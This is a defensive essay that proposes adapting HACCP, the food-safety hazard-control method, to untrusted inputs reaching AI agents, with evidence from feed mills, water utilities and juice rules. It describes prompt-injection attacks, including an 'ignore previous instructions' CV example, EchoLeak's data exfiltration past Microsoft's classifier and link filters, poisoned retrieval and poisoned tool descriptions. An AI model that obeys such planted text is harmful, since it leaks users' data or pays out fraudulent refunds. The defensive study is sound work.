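# Hazard analysis and control points for untrusted inputs to AI agents

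## AI agents that read untrusted data, and a method from food safety

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP, pronounced "hassip") is a method for making food safe. A company that uses it lists what could make its product dangerous, chooses the production steps where it can stop each danger, sets a measurable limit for each of those steps, and checks that production stays within the limits. Engineers and microbiologists developed the method for the American space programme in the 1960s, and food producers in most rich countries now follow some version of it.

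AI agents are programs in which a language model reads material, decides what to do, and does it through other software. Much of what they read comes from strangers, through web pages, emails, attached documents, and the results that other programs return. Some of it is wrong and some is hostile. An agent that refused all such material would be useless, so developers have to accept unsafe inputs and deal with them during processing. Food companies have done this for decades with inputs such as raw chicken, using a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). There appears to be no published application of HACCP to the inputs of AI agents, so this use is a proposal rather than an established practice, and whether it would work is an open question.

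### What an agent does with a support ticket

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. The system is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software, called the harness, feeds the model text and carries out its requests. The tools are whatever the harness can operate for the model, such as a search engine or a payment system.

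An agent that handles customer support for an online shop might be able to read tickets, search the web, query the shop's order database, issue refunds and send email. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The harness combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the ticket into one block of text. The model reads the text and writes a continuation, in this case a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The model can't run the query itself, so the harness recognises the request, runs the query and adds the result to the end of the text. The model continues from there and requests a web search to check whether the manufacturer has reported a fault with the lids, and the harness adds the page it finds. The model then requests a refund, followed by an email to the customer. The loop stops when the model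 writes a closing message with no tool request. This sequence of reading, deciding and acting is the agent pipeline.

Outside content enters that pipeline in more places than the ticket. Anyone who can publish a web page can write text that the search step may retrieve. Even the shop's own order database contains outside content, because its name and delivery-note fields hold whatever customers typed at the checkout. If the agent keeps notes between tickets, those can carry outside content too, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious inputs can stay in an agent's memory and reappear in later decisions. All of this is untrusted input, meaning any content reaching the agent that its operator or user did not write or check. In the kettle case, the shop can vouch for little text beyond the standing instructions and the tool descriptions, and for the descriptions only if it wrote the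 tools itself.

### One stream of text

This matters mainly because the model receives the shop's instructions and everybody else's words through the same channel. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks of this kind, explains that an agent's software joins text from sources of very different trustworthiness into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the same layers of the model process all of them. The harness can put a heading such as "customer ticket, treat as data" above the untrusted part, but the heading is also text in the sequence, and the model may not give it the weight that the shop intended.

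Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that no such fix is available for language models, because they only predict the next token and don't separate data from instructions. David C, who wrote the piece and is a technical director at the centre, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

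In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act against its user or operator. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Most earlier work on malicious prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing them, which is the direct form. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, an attacker needs no access to the model and can leave text where the model is likely to find it. They distinguished passive delivery, through a web page that a search may turn up, from active delivery, such as an email sent to an inbox that a model processes. They also found that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when it was invisible to a person reading the page. An attacker can also use a small injection to instruct the model to fetch a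 longer one from somewhere else.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer's system that instructs a model to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, then supplies the candidate's CV. After the education entries, the CV contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit for the job. If the model complies, it is treating the candidate's text as an instruction from the employer.

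The problem there is one of authority. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical case as having three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no right to direct it. The support agent's case is messier because the person who writes a ticket does have some authority. A customer may ask for a refund on a broken kettle but not for a stranger's address, and both requests would arrive through the same channel in similar language.

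This is also why attacks are hard to recognise by their wording. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a study of weaknesses in the servers that connect agents to tools, observes that the planted text often consists of harmless-looking sentences that become malicious only in the context of the task. For example, "Please send a copy of the order history to the address below" is a legitimate request if it comes from the shop's manager, but an attempt to steal data if it comes from anyone else. The model may also ignore even an obvious attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between the presence of an injection in the input and its success in steering the model, which is important when deciding what to measure.

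The harm a successful attack can do depends on what the agent can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The support agent has all three, because it can access the order database, read tickets and web pages, and send email. It can also pay out money. The Frontier Model Forum discusses one remedy, which is to never give an agent all three capabilities at once, but concedes that this makes agents less useful. The shop's support agent couldn't do its job without reading tickets, and could do very little of it without seeing orders or writing to customers.

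### Food for astronauts

The food safety method arose from a similar problem. William Sperber and Richard Stier tell the history in Food Safety Magazine's *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP*. In 1959 the Pillsbury Company joined the American space programme as a contractor, to make small cubes of food that would not crumble in zero gravity. The food also had to be safe, since food poisoning would endanger the mission. Paul Lachance, who ran flight food at NASA, set strict limits on microbes. He and Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's lead microbiologist, worked with scientists from the US Army laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts. Quality control at the time consisted of testing the finished product, and the group soon found that to be confident a batch was safe, a manufacturer had to test so much of it that little remained to eat.

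During the Gemini flights, the team tested end products thoroughly and destroyed one batch after another when something looked wrong, as Lachance recalls in NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. NASA also found that many of the ingredients it bought were contaminated with disease-causing bacteria or viruses. Lachance recalled in the magazine *Food Quality & Safety* that the team needed to screen for *Salmonella*, a known problem with chicken, eggs and milk products.

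The solution came from engineering. From 1963 the Apollo Program Office issued reliability guidelines to all its contractors, based in part on a military procedure called failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would follow. NASA wrote the guidelines for spacecraft hardware, but it also classed food as critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman applied them to food. They arrived at three rules: find the points in the process where a hazard could enter, work out how to prevent or control it at each of those points, and measure there frequently. NASA also required meticulous records.

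Accounts of HACCP's origins differ slightly. Sperber and Stier trace the idea of critical control points to NASA's engineering management and, apparently, to munitions factories before that, where it helped to make shells reliable. Weinroth, Belk and Belk (2018), in *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*, say that the programme adapted the Natick laboratories' methods for ensuring the quality of medical supplies. In both accounts, food scientists borrowed the method from other fields, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to apply it to AI agents. However, attackers can design inputs to get past an agent's checks, a problem that shells and food do not present.

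Pillsbury began using the system in its own factories after glass turned up in one of its infant cereals, and presented it to the industry at a conference in 1971. The company soon added two more principles, on critical limits and corrective actions, based on its experience. An American advisory committee brought the total to seven in 1992. According to Weinroth and colleagues, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food-standards body, adopted HACCP guidelines the following year.

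### The seven principles

The standard American statement of the method is *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), from the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF). It defines a hazard as something biological, chemical or physical that is reasonably likely to cause illness or injury if uncontrolled. A critical control point is a step at which the company can apply control, and where control is essential to prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Before identifying either, a team describes the food and who will eat it, draws a flow diagram of the process, and walks the floor to check that the diagram is accurate. The team then applies the principles, illustrated here with a kitchen that cooks chicken.

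| Principle | Cooking chicken |
|---|---|
| 1. Conduct a hazard analysis | Raw chicken may carry *Salmonella*, which can make people ill if it survives. |
| 2. Determine the critical control points | Cooking kills it, and no later step in the kitchen will. |
| 3. Establish critical limits | The thickest part of the meat must reach 74°C (165°F), the usual American figure for poultry. |
| 4. Establish monitoring procedures | The cook puts a probe thermometer into the thickest piece of every batch. |
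| 5. Establish corrective actions | A batch that reads low goes back into the oven, and the cook finds out why it was low. |
| 6. Establish verification procedures | The manager regularly tests the thermometer in iced water and reviews the temperature log. |
| 7. Establish record-keeping | The cook writes down the time and temperature of each batch and initials the entry. |

Nobody in that kitchen tests for *Salmonella*. NACMCF advises against relying on microbiological tests for monitoring, because they take too long and a practical number of samples will seldom detect low levels of contamination. Dairies judge pasteurised milk by the time and temperature of heating for the same reason. The measurement can be even more indirect. In the committee's worked example, a team making frozen beef patties decides that the meat needs the equivalent of 155°F for 16 seconds. One plant measures the temperature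 inside the patties as they leave the oven. Another does not routinely measure it, and instead controls the oven's temperature and humidity, the speed of the belt, and the thickness and composition of the patties. Either plan is sound if someone has shown scientifically that keeping within its limits kills the bacteria, even in the part of the patty that heats most slowly.

Lepper, Goodrich-Schneider and colleagues state in *HACCP*, a University of Florida fact sheet, that the method aims to reduce the possibility of a hazard getting into the product to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it. The method also assumes ordinary hygiene, such as clean equipment and pest control, which the trade calls prerequisite programmes. These are necessary because a dirty chopping board can still poison people even if the kitchen keeps a perfect thermometer log.

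### Hubert's proposal

The closest precedent for applying this method to agents is *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*, a blog post by the Dutch software developer Bert Hubert. It covers cybersecurity in general and does not discuss agents or language models.

Hubert criticises governments and companies for treating security as something to buy when they call for investment in cybersecurity. Good refrigerators and chopping boards in four colours, he writes, make a kitchen safe only when people use them properly all the time and measure that they are doing so. He finds several similarities between food safety and cybersecurity. Germs and intruders are both invisible, contamination can come through a supplier, one careless employee can undo everyone else's work, and a fault can go unnoticed for years before it hurts anybody.

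Hubert is most useful on the details of compliance. He gives the example of a rule that hot food not eaten immediately must stay at 135°F (57°C) or above, and that staff must check its temperature every four hours or label it with a discard time. Under such a rule, failing to measure is itself a violation, even if the food stayed hot. Hubert also notes that nobody can certify a HACCP plan in advance, and that the plan must include procedures for checking compliance and correcting problems. He infers that food companies must design their processes so that compliance is feasible, because they can't claim that a process is too complex to monitor, an excuse he says still works in computing.

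This last point is quite relevant to agents, because their builders can always claim that a language model is too complicated to monitor. The post is far from a plan, however, because it names no critical control point for any computer system and proposes no limit that an operator could measure. Hubert also doesn't discuss the biggest difference between the two fields, which is that attackers, unlike germs, can learn what the defenses are and plan around them.

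Hubert may not have been the first to connect the two subjects. Food Safety Magazine's *Food and Beverage Industry Cyber Security Risk Management* (2017) discussed whether a safety culture built on HACCP could help food companies with their own cyber risks. Researchers have also considered other safety engineering methods for language models. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) catalogues risk-management strategies from outside computing, including failure mode and effects analysis, which NASA's food team had to work with.

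### Six premises

An argument for using HACCP on agents depends on six claims. The early ones matter most, because NACMCF warns that a plan built on a faulty hazard analysis will be ineffective however well people follow it.

1. Builders can list the serious hazards in advance. Food companies have decades of outbreaks to learn from. For agents, a list of dangerous phrases is hopeless, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways, as both David C and Willison point out. A list of dangerous outcomes is more promising. Greshake and colleagues classified injection attacks by threat (information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability), and chose threats over techniques so that the scheme would survive improvements in technique. The shop's own list might begin with refunds to people who are owed nothing and with order records leaving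 by email.

2. For each hazard there is a step that removes it or makes it acceptably rare. A cannery has heat. Some food businesses have nothing comparable, and Sperber and Stier say that people were wrong to expect HACCP to make fresh produce or raw meat free of pathogens, because definitive controls like pasteurisation aren't available at the farm or at the table. Agents could turn out to be more like salad than like canned soup. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and if he is right then no step inside the model will do the oven's job. He recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point, since the agent's actions pass through it. A control placed there would leave the planted instruction intact and block the refund, which is a different thing from cooking the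 chicken but might be enough.

3. A measurable limit shows whether that step is under control. Some limits on an agent would be at least as crisp as a temperature; a ceiling on refunds is one. Others would depend on the score from a detector, and here the gap between presence and success comes back. Developers train such detectors to tell clean inputs from injected ones, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cautions that a detector may pick up the wording of an attack without showing whether the attack controls the model's response.

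4. Somebody, or some piece of software, can read the limit during operation and act on every breach. Agents have an advantage over kitchens here, because a harness can log every step, and NACMCF prefers continuous monitoring wherever it is feasible. They also have a handicap, which is speed. An undercooked batch can wait on the counter while the cook thinks, whereas an email has gone as soon as the agent sends it. Asking a person to approve each action slows things down, but the Frontier Model Forum doubts whether every such arrangement amounts to real oversight, given that some users click through the requests without reading them.

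5. Evidence can show that the control works. A food company can heat contaminated patties in a laboratory, count the survivors, and expect next year's *Salmonella* to behave in much the same way. An attacker can study a defence and keep rewording until something gets through. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since in web security, where the opponent gets to choose which attack to send, 95% is a failing grade. Of the six premises this is probably the one on which the analogy with food is under most strain.

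6. Organizations keep doing what the plan says. This is Hubert's real subject, and it has little to do with whether the hazard is a bacterium or a sentence. Lepper and colleagues caution that merely legislating HACCP does not guarantee safe food: a company has to develop its plan properly, put it into effect, and go on reviewing and improving it. A shop that sets a refund ceiling in January, raises it in March because customers complained, and never looks at the log would have a plan of the same kind as a kitchen whose cooks fill in the temperatures from memory at the end of the shift.

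## Where control points made food and water safer

The evidence on how well HACCP has worked for food is thinner than its popularity suggests. Governments have often imposed it on a whole industry at once, soon after a bad outbreak and alongside other reforms, so researchers rarely have an unaffected group for comparison. *The effect of hazard analysis critical control point programs on microbial contamination* (Wilhelm, Rajic and colleagues, 2011), a review of published research on slaughterhouses, found only 19 studies that reported microbial tests from both before and after HACCP.

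A few places have kept records good enough to be worth a close look, and the most detailed come from Swedish feed mills.

### Swedish chicken feed

Sweden has controlled *Salmonella* in animal feed and on farms since the 1960s, and its rules tolerate no strain in feed, livestock or food. Infections there are rare enough for vets to trace, whereas in several other European countries so many strains circulate at once that it is hard to tell which came from feed. Wierup (2023) used Swedish records from 1982 to 2005 to assess whether HACCP had made a difference, in *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*.

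Endpoint testing, the sampling of finished products that NASA's food team had found so wasteful, failed at one feed mill. For about seven months from December 1981, the mill sent out feed that carried a strain called *Salmonella* Livingstone. The mill heat-treated its poultry feed and stepped up its testing, particularly of finished feed after the heat treatment, but the tests found nothing. Meanwhile, 80 of the 197 flocks of broilers (chickens raised for meat) that ate the feed caught the infection. These flocks ate feed from no other mill, and their chicks all came from one hatchery whose own tests were clean. Nobody found the strain until the end of the seven months, when it turned up inside the mill's production line. A very small number of bacteria can infect a young chick, and the feed probably held too few for the samples to pick up.

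The outbreak led the feed industry to adopt monitoring based on HACCP. For broiler feed, Swedish law now requires heat treatment and weekly samples from five places: the pit where ingredients arrive, the filter of the dust extraction system, the room that holds the pellet coolers, the tops of the coolers, and the top of the bin for finished feed. Four of the five samples are dust, which gathers from everything that passes through the mill and is therefore presumably more likely to reveal contamination than a scoop of feed.

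Wierup calls these places critical control points, but sampling dust removes no bacteria. By NACMCF's definition, the control is the heat treatment and whatever the mill does after a positive result, and the national guidelines call for action after every positive. Swedish mills had been heating poultry feed since 1972, a decade before the outbreak, so HACCP gave them a way to find where the existing treatment was failing or where bacteria were getting back in after it, rather than a new way to kill *Salmonella*.

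Over the 15 years after 1991, the mills increased their sampling from about 4,400 samples a year to 10,000, yet the number that contained *Salmonella* fell from roughly 88 a year (about 2.0%) to 30 (0.3%). The number of infected broiler flocks fell from about 40 a year to fewer than five in good years, and it has mostly stayed below ten while Swedish chicken production has almost tripled.

It is harder to say whether HACCP caused the improvement. The scheme covered all the country's approved commercial mills, so there is no control group. Wierup also has no figures for contamination in the mills before HACCP, so the 2.0% is for mills already using it.

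The timing is also unclear. Wierup mostly says that the industry introduced HACCP in 1991 and that the state made it compulsory in 1994. However, the caption to a chart of infected flocks dates the voluntary scheme to 1984 and the compulsory one to 1991. Wierup also writes that mills began to adopt HACCP gradually in 1988, when the number of infected flocks started to fall. If the mills began in 1991 instead, the decline started three years before its supposed cause.

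Other things changed in the same decade. In 1984 the state made testing flocks before slaughter compulsory and stopped paying 90% of the cost of destroying infected ones, leaving producers to insure themselves. In 1985 the flock sampling method changed, and in 1987 the mills began to test finished feed that they had not heated. Wierup notes that infections did not fall in the four years after the compensation ended, which is evidence against a purely financial explanation, and attributes the fall mostly to HACCP and partly to the incentives. That is probably right, but the two effects are hard to separate, because a farmer who bears the loss of an infected flock will want clean feed, and a mill with worried customers has a good reason to take a positive sample seriously.

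An unplanned comparison between companies is in some ways more informative than the national trend. By 2004 every Swedish feed company was using HACCP. The largest, which Wierup calls Company A, then replaced most of its safe soymeal supply with imports from crushing plants with unknown or bad *Salmonella* records. Its consignments of imported vegetable protein were 2.4 times as likely to contain *Salmonella* as those of its competitors. In 2004 and 2005, feed from two of its mills infected 78 pig herds.

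Company A had control plans, and Swedish mills also had to test risky ingredients before use and treat contaminated loads with organic acids. Wierup thinks the ingredients were probably too heavily contaminated for these controls to work, and that the company managed its monitoring poorly. Company A made about 75% of the country's feed, but monitoring had found that it accounted for 87% of the contaminated samples. A control that works for one supplier's soymeal can evidently fail with another's, so a change of supplier calls for a new hazard analysis. A developer who connects an agent to a new and dirtier source of text would likewise need a new analysis, because the existing controls were designed for the old source.

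A control plan can still work when ingredients are contaminated. Wierup describes a Norwegian soybean-crushing plant that found *Salmonella* in 34% of its samples of incoming beans, and identified 92 varieties of the bacteria, yet produced safe soymeal for 19 years. This is an encouraging precedent for agents because the plant didn't need clean or even consistent inputs.

### Icelandic tap water

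Iceland classified drinking water as food in 1995, which required its water utilities to adopt preventive plans. Larger utilities used an adapted form of HACCP, and smaller ones used a simpler five-step version. The World Health Organization has recommended such plans, which it calls "water safety plans", since 2004. About 95% of Icelandic tap water is untreated groundwater, so utilities there have to keep contamination out rather than rely on chlorine to correct a mistake at the spring.

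*Benefits of Water Safety Plans* (Gunnarsdottir, Gardarsson and colleagues, 2012) analysed more than a decade of water tests and medical records from Iceland. After utilities adopted plans, fewer samples exceeded 10 bacterial colonies per millilitre, a sign of less microbial growth in the pipes, and utilities broke the legal standards less often (both p < 0.001). People in areas with a plan were 14% less likely to have a recorded case of diarrhoea. However, the average bacterial count fell significantly at only two of the five Icelandic locations examined individually, according to *Water quality, compliance, and health outcomes among utilities implementing Water Safety Plans* (Setty, Kayser and colleagues).

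Two years later, three of the Icelandic researchers explained the 14% figure in *Áhrif gæðakerfa vatnsveitna á lýðheilsu* ("The effect of water utilities' quality systems on public health"; Gunnarsdóttir, Garðarsson and Sigmundsdóttir, 2014). They used monthly diarrhoea counts from seven health centres whose local utility had adopted a plan between 1997 and 2009. The median rate fell 14%, from 1.60 to 1.37 cases per 1,000 residents a month. The mean fell 31%, from 2.74 to 1.88, because rates in the worst months fell sharply. Before the plans, one month in twenty had a rate above 9.37; afterwards, one in twenty was above 4.90. This pattern fits a method designed to prevent contamination incidents, which ought to have its largest effect on the worst months.

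The centres varied a great deal. Here they are in order of how many months of data each had from before its utility adopted a plan, with mean monthly diarrhoea cases per 1,000 residents.

| Health centre | Months of data before | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17 | 6.01 | 2.15 | −64% |
| V17 | 21 | 11.19 | 2.59 | −77% |
| V16 | 34 | 5.22 | 2.48 | −52% |
| V1 | 48 | 2.16 | 1.59 | −26% |
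| V15 | 53 | 0.84 | 1.02 | +21% |
| V0 | 68 | 1.12 | 0.84 | −25% |
| V9 | 117 | 2.07 | 1.76 | −15% |

Rates fell at six of the seven centres, and the fall was statistically significant at five. The three largest falls were at the centres with the shortest "before" periods. The national disease register started at about the same time as the first plans, so the early rates at those centres may partly reflect how doctors recorded cases when the register was new, or a few bad seasons.

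The researchers partly addressed this by checking whether pneumonia, which people don't catch from tap water, had changed in the same way at three centres. It had not, and two of those centres, V16 and V17, had some of the biggest falls in diarrhoea. A general change in record-keeping is therefore unlikely to explain the falls, but a local outbreak of stomach bugs could still have happened to end at the same time.

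Comparisons between parts of Iceland are weaker evidence. Four centres in areas with a plan from 1998 onwards averaged 0.94 cases, against 1.63 at seven centres in areas that never had one, but the utilities in the first group were all large and most in the second were small. Small supplies have more problems anyway. *Implementing risk based approaches to improve drinking water quality in small water supplies* (2023) reports that faecal contamination is 11 times as common in smaller Nordic supplies as in larger ones. All twelve waterborne outbreaks recorded in Iceland between 1997 and 2010 struck utilities without a plan, but this evidence is limited in the same way because all twelve utilities were small.

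Setty and colleagues tried to repeat the Icelandic work in France and Spain, where utilities chlorinate their water. At three sites, they could compare results with a nearby area that had no plan. At one French site, cases of acute gastroenteritis rose by 7% after the plan began, but they rose by 11% in the comparison area, so the plan may have prevented about 4% of cases (p = 0.043). At another French site, cases fell by 12%, but they fell by 13% in the comparison area. A before-and-after study would have wrongly suggested that the plan did harm at the first site and good at the second, which is a good reason to be careful with the Swedish and Icelandic results.

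At the Spanish site, adults in the areas with plans had significantly more illness, the opposite of the expected result. The site's data came from hospital records that probably capture only 1–2% of cases, and a single outbreak from another source could have produced the increase. The study had a potential conflict of interest because the water company Suez helped fund it and employed several of its authors.

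It is uncertain how closely the Icelandic utilities followed their plans. *Icelandic experience with water safety plans* (Gunnarsdottir, Gardarsson and Bartram, 2012) studied 16 of them, serving about two-thirds of the population, and found missing documentation and a lack of regular internal and external audits. Any health gains therefore came from plans that were not checked very thoroughly. Staff nevertheless thought that the plans had brought many benefits, and that even drawing one up had changed attitudes at work.

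### American meat and juice

In 1993, undercooked burgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 Americans ill and killed four children. The US Department of Agriculture responded with a rule, finalized in 1996, that required HACCP in meat and poultry plants. Weinroth and colleagues report that the department's economists later credited HACCP with a 20% reduction in foodborne illness in the United States by 2003. People in the field often quote this figure, but Weinroth and colleagues don't explain how the economists separated the effect of HACCP from other changes after the outbreak. Restaurants, for instance, had their own reasons to cook burgers longer. The figure may be correct, but it is weak evidence that HACCP works.

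The evidence on juice is better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a HACCP rule for juice in January 2001, after several outbreaks. Contaminated apple juice had made 70 people ill and killed a child in 1996, and unpasteurised orange juice had caused 423 illnesses in 1999 and 88 in 2000. Besides a HACCP plan, the rule requires a treatment that cuts the most resistant pathogen by a factor of 100,000 (a five-log reduction). Pasteurisation does this, and the FDA also allows alternatives such as ultraviolet light.

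Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated the rule's effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Using national records of foodborne illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008, they found that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost. The FDA had forecast at least 6,000. Much of the gap may be because the study counted recorded illnesses, and most people with food poisoning never appear in official records.

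This design is stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison, but it measures the effect of the whole rule, not of HACCP alone. Krug, Chapin and colleagues note in a University of Florida guide to the rule that a juice plan must be backed by good manufacturing practices and sanitation procedures, in addition to the compulsory treatment. FDA's *Food Labeling* rule had also required warnings on untreated juice since 1998. A law that simply ordered all processors to pasteurise might well have prevented most of the same illnesses. The case for the rest of HACCP is that without monitoring, nobody would know when a pasteuriser had stopped working.

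A study of eggs gives another reason for caution. In *A retrospective review of the economic impact* (2016), Minor and Parrett applied the same design to the same years of data and found that an FDA rule on *Salmonella* in eggs had prevented between 308 and 434 illnesses a year, even though the rule was still only a proposal. Egg producers may have cleaned up early because they expected regulation, which does happen. But the design may also pick up improvements that would have occurred without any rule, in which case it could do the same for juice.

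### What the successes have in common

None of these studies is conclusive, but their results are consistent enough to suggest that HACCP can reduce harm under the right conditions. The successful programmes shared several of those conditions.

The Swedish mills and the juice processors knew which hazards they needed to control. The mills were looking for *Salmonella*, and the processors had a short list of bacteria that had already made people ill. At one of the French water sites, by contrast, the plan put little emphasis on microbes because managers trusted their groundwater and wanted to use as little chlorine as possible. Bacterial counts rose after they adopted the plan.

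Feed and juice also had a treatment, such as heat, that worked against the hazard. Iceland had no such treatment, which suggests that keeping a hazard out can be enough when the source is already clean. An agent that reads strangers' email doesn't have a clean source, and neither do food businesses with no kill step.

Measurement was frequent, and in Sweden it was also done outside the mill. During the 1982 outbreak, routine testing of flocks on farms revealed a problem that the mill's own tests had missed. Builders of agents could easily neglect this kind of outside check. A shop that judges its support agent only by the agent's own logs could miss problems in the same way. It would also want reports from the accountant who reconciles refunds against returned goods, and from customers whose data has turned up somewhere it shouldn't.

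Finally, contamination was expensive for the people who could prevent it. Swedish mills are not allowed to deliver contaminated feed, and producers pay to have infected chickens and contaminated food destroyed. Prevention is cheap by comparison. The industry puts the total cost of controlling *Salmonella* in feed mills at less than 1% of the price of feed. With the shop's agent, the incentive to prevent failure depends on the hazard. If a planted instruction triggers a false refund, the shop loses the money and will want to fix the problem. But most of the harm falls on customers if the instruction sends order records to a stranger, and the shop may not find out.

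## What can be wrong with an input, by accident or by design

A clear definition of "hazard" helps in testing the first of the six premises, that builders can list the serious hazards in advance.

### Hazards, causes, likelihood and severity

For an AI agent, a hazard is something in an input, or a condition of the input, that can cause harm if nobody controls it. This definition follows the international Codex guidelines, which long defined a food hazard as an agent in food, or a condition of food, that could harm health.

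People who write about agents often use "prompt injection" for the planted text, the act of planting it and the leak that follows. A hazard analysis must separate these. In a kitchen, *Salmonella* is the hazard, and an infected flock or a dirty knife is its cause. Severity is how ill people would get, and likelihood is how often that would happen if the kitchen did nothing to prevent it. In the online shop, the hazard might be a sentence in a ticket that asks for another customer's address. A thief may have written it, or a customer may have pasted in someone else's message without reading all of it. The harm is the same either way, and a control that stops the agent from disclosing the address works in both cases.

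NACMCF splits the analysis into two stages. The team first lists everything that could plausibly be in the food. It then judges the severity and likelihood of each item and drops from the plan any danger it considers very improbable. The Codex definition of a hazard, by contrast, requires only the potential to do harm. The difference matters when something that everyone thought improbable happens, as it did with infant formula in 2025.

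### Five kinds of bad input

**Planted instructions.** The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In the attack described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an outsider sent an employee an email that read like a normal business request. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

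Microsoft had controls against this. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and browser rules blocked images from unapproved sites. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a way around each one. They reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call a "real-world" exploit, worked against a real product, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against a real customer.

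**Planted falsehoods.** An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with false information alone, without giving it any instructions. Someone could publish a page announcing that a manufacturer has recalled a kettle and that retailers owe every buyer a refund. A shop's agent might find the page and pay out while following the shop's own rules, and a detector that looks for commands would not catch it. In a laboratory test reported in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to a store of millions. The systems that looked up answers there gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. In commercial use, Microsoft has found "summarize" buttons on websites that also get the reader's assistant to remember the site as a trusted source.

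**Honest errors.** Information can also be wrong because it is old or incomplete. If the shop's order database lags behind its payment system, the agent may not see that a customer has already had a refund, and may pay again. An out-of-date check in ordinary automation led to Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025, according to the company's account. A program checked that its plan for directing traffic was newer than the one in use, but ran so slowly that an even newer plan was in place by the time it applied its own. It overwrote the newer plan, a clean-up program then deleted the old one, and a database service that many other companies rely on became unreachable.

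Length can cause errors too. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 language models to summarise web pages. When the models received everything the web server had sent, 25.8% of the runs failed, mostly because the page was longer than the model could take in. When they received plain text extracted from the same pages, 0.7% failed. Those failures were visible, but a harness that silently cuts off the end of a long page could give the model a returns policy without the exceptions at the bottom.

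**Poisoned tool descriptions.** Whoever writes a tool's description can hide instructions in it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass on their contents. The results a tool returns are also a risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can do damage as software and as a source of injections.

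**Data the agent should not have.** Some content is accurate and harmless in itself but should not have reached this agent. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, told customers that a bug in its connection for AI agents could have exposed some companies' data to users at other companies. No attacker was involved. This hazard also makes the others worse, because an agent can leak only data it has received. EchoLeak worked only if confidential material was in the model's context at the same time as the attacker's email.

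All five can arise by accident or by design, as the shop's own list might show.

| Hazard | How it could happen by accident | How someone could cause it on purpose | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from someone with no authority | A customer pastes in a scam email to ask if it is genuine | A thief writes a ticket that asks for order records | Order records go to a stranger |
| False statement | A blogger confuses two models of kettle | Someone publishes a fake recall notice | The shop refunds people it owes nothing |
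| Old or incomplete result | The order database lags behind the payment system | A fraudster files two claims within a minute | The shop pays twice |
| Misleading tool description | A developer changes a tool and forgets to update the description | A supplier hides an instruction in the description | Customer data goes to the wrong service |
| Data the agent should not have | A faulty query returns a whole street's orders | An employee widens the agent's access in order to steal data | One customer's details appear in a reply to another |

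Writing this table took no special knowledge, which gives some support to the first premise. Estimating how likely each entry is would be much harder.

### How often planted instructions appear

The large public counts all concern planted instructions, and they measure rather different things.

Khodayari and colleagues produced the most useful estimate by searching 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They got 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers checked the matches, some of them in groups, and kept 12,075. These were on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) across 285 of the 24.8 million sites. The study's headline total of 15,387 can't be used to work out a rate because it also includes results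 from two other search services, which the researchers queried specifically for injections.

Few of these injections were attempts to steal anything. Site operators wrote about 81% of the ones from Common Crawl for their own sites. In the full collection, the most common type told AI systems to return random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, or to expose bots filling in forms. Only 13, on ten sites, were meant to extract secrets.

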